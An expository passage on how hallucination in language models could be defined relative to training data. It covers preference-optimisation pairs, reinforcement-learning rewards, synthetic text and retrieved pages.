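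Some of the later data come from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. If a worse answer names Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, that claim is in the training data, so a model that repeats it has not hallucinated under the strict definition. A sensible version of that definition would have to exclude rejected answers. The support definition can already exclude them, because a label that marks an answer as worse is hardly evidence that the answer is true.

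Hallucination is harder to measure against training data in reinforcement learning, because the model writes much of its own training text. For example, it may attempt a sum many times while a program rewards the correct results. If all its attempts count as training data, the data may contain both 40,694 and 40,695 as answers to 14159 + 26535, and neither answer is a hallucination under the strict definition. If none of them count, the correct answer may be absent from the data even though the program confirmed it. The reward distinguishes the two answers, so a measure of support should include it. A developer who keeps only the questions and the final model has lost that evidence.

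Whether text written by other models supports a claim also depends on how the text was produced or checked, which a search for matching words cannot reveal. A synthetic biography full of invented details is no evidence for those details, even if the training data contains thousands of copies. But synthetic sums that a calculator has checked are good evidence for the rules of addition.

Text that a model retrieves while answering is part of the input, not training data, because it doesn't change the weights. A measure that ignored retrieved text would count nearly every correct answer about recent news as a hallucination.

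Retrieval also makes support easier to check. Without publishing any training data, a company can show users which pages its model retrieved, and anyone can compare the answer with those pages. The *HalluHard* results with web search suggest that this check is still necessary. But when the pages do not support a claim, the model may have learned it in training, and only someone with access to the training data can find out.
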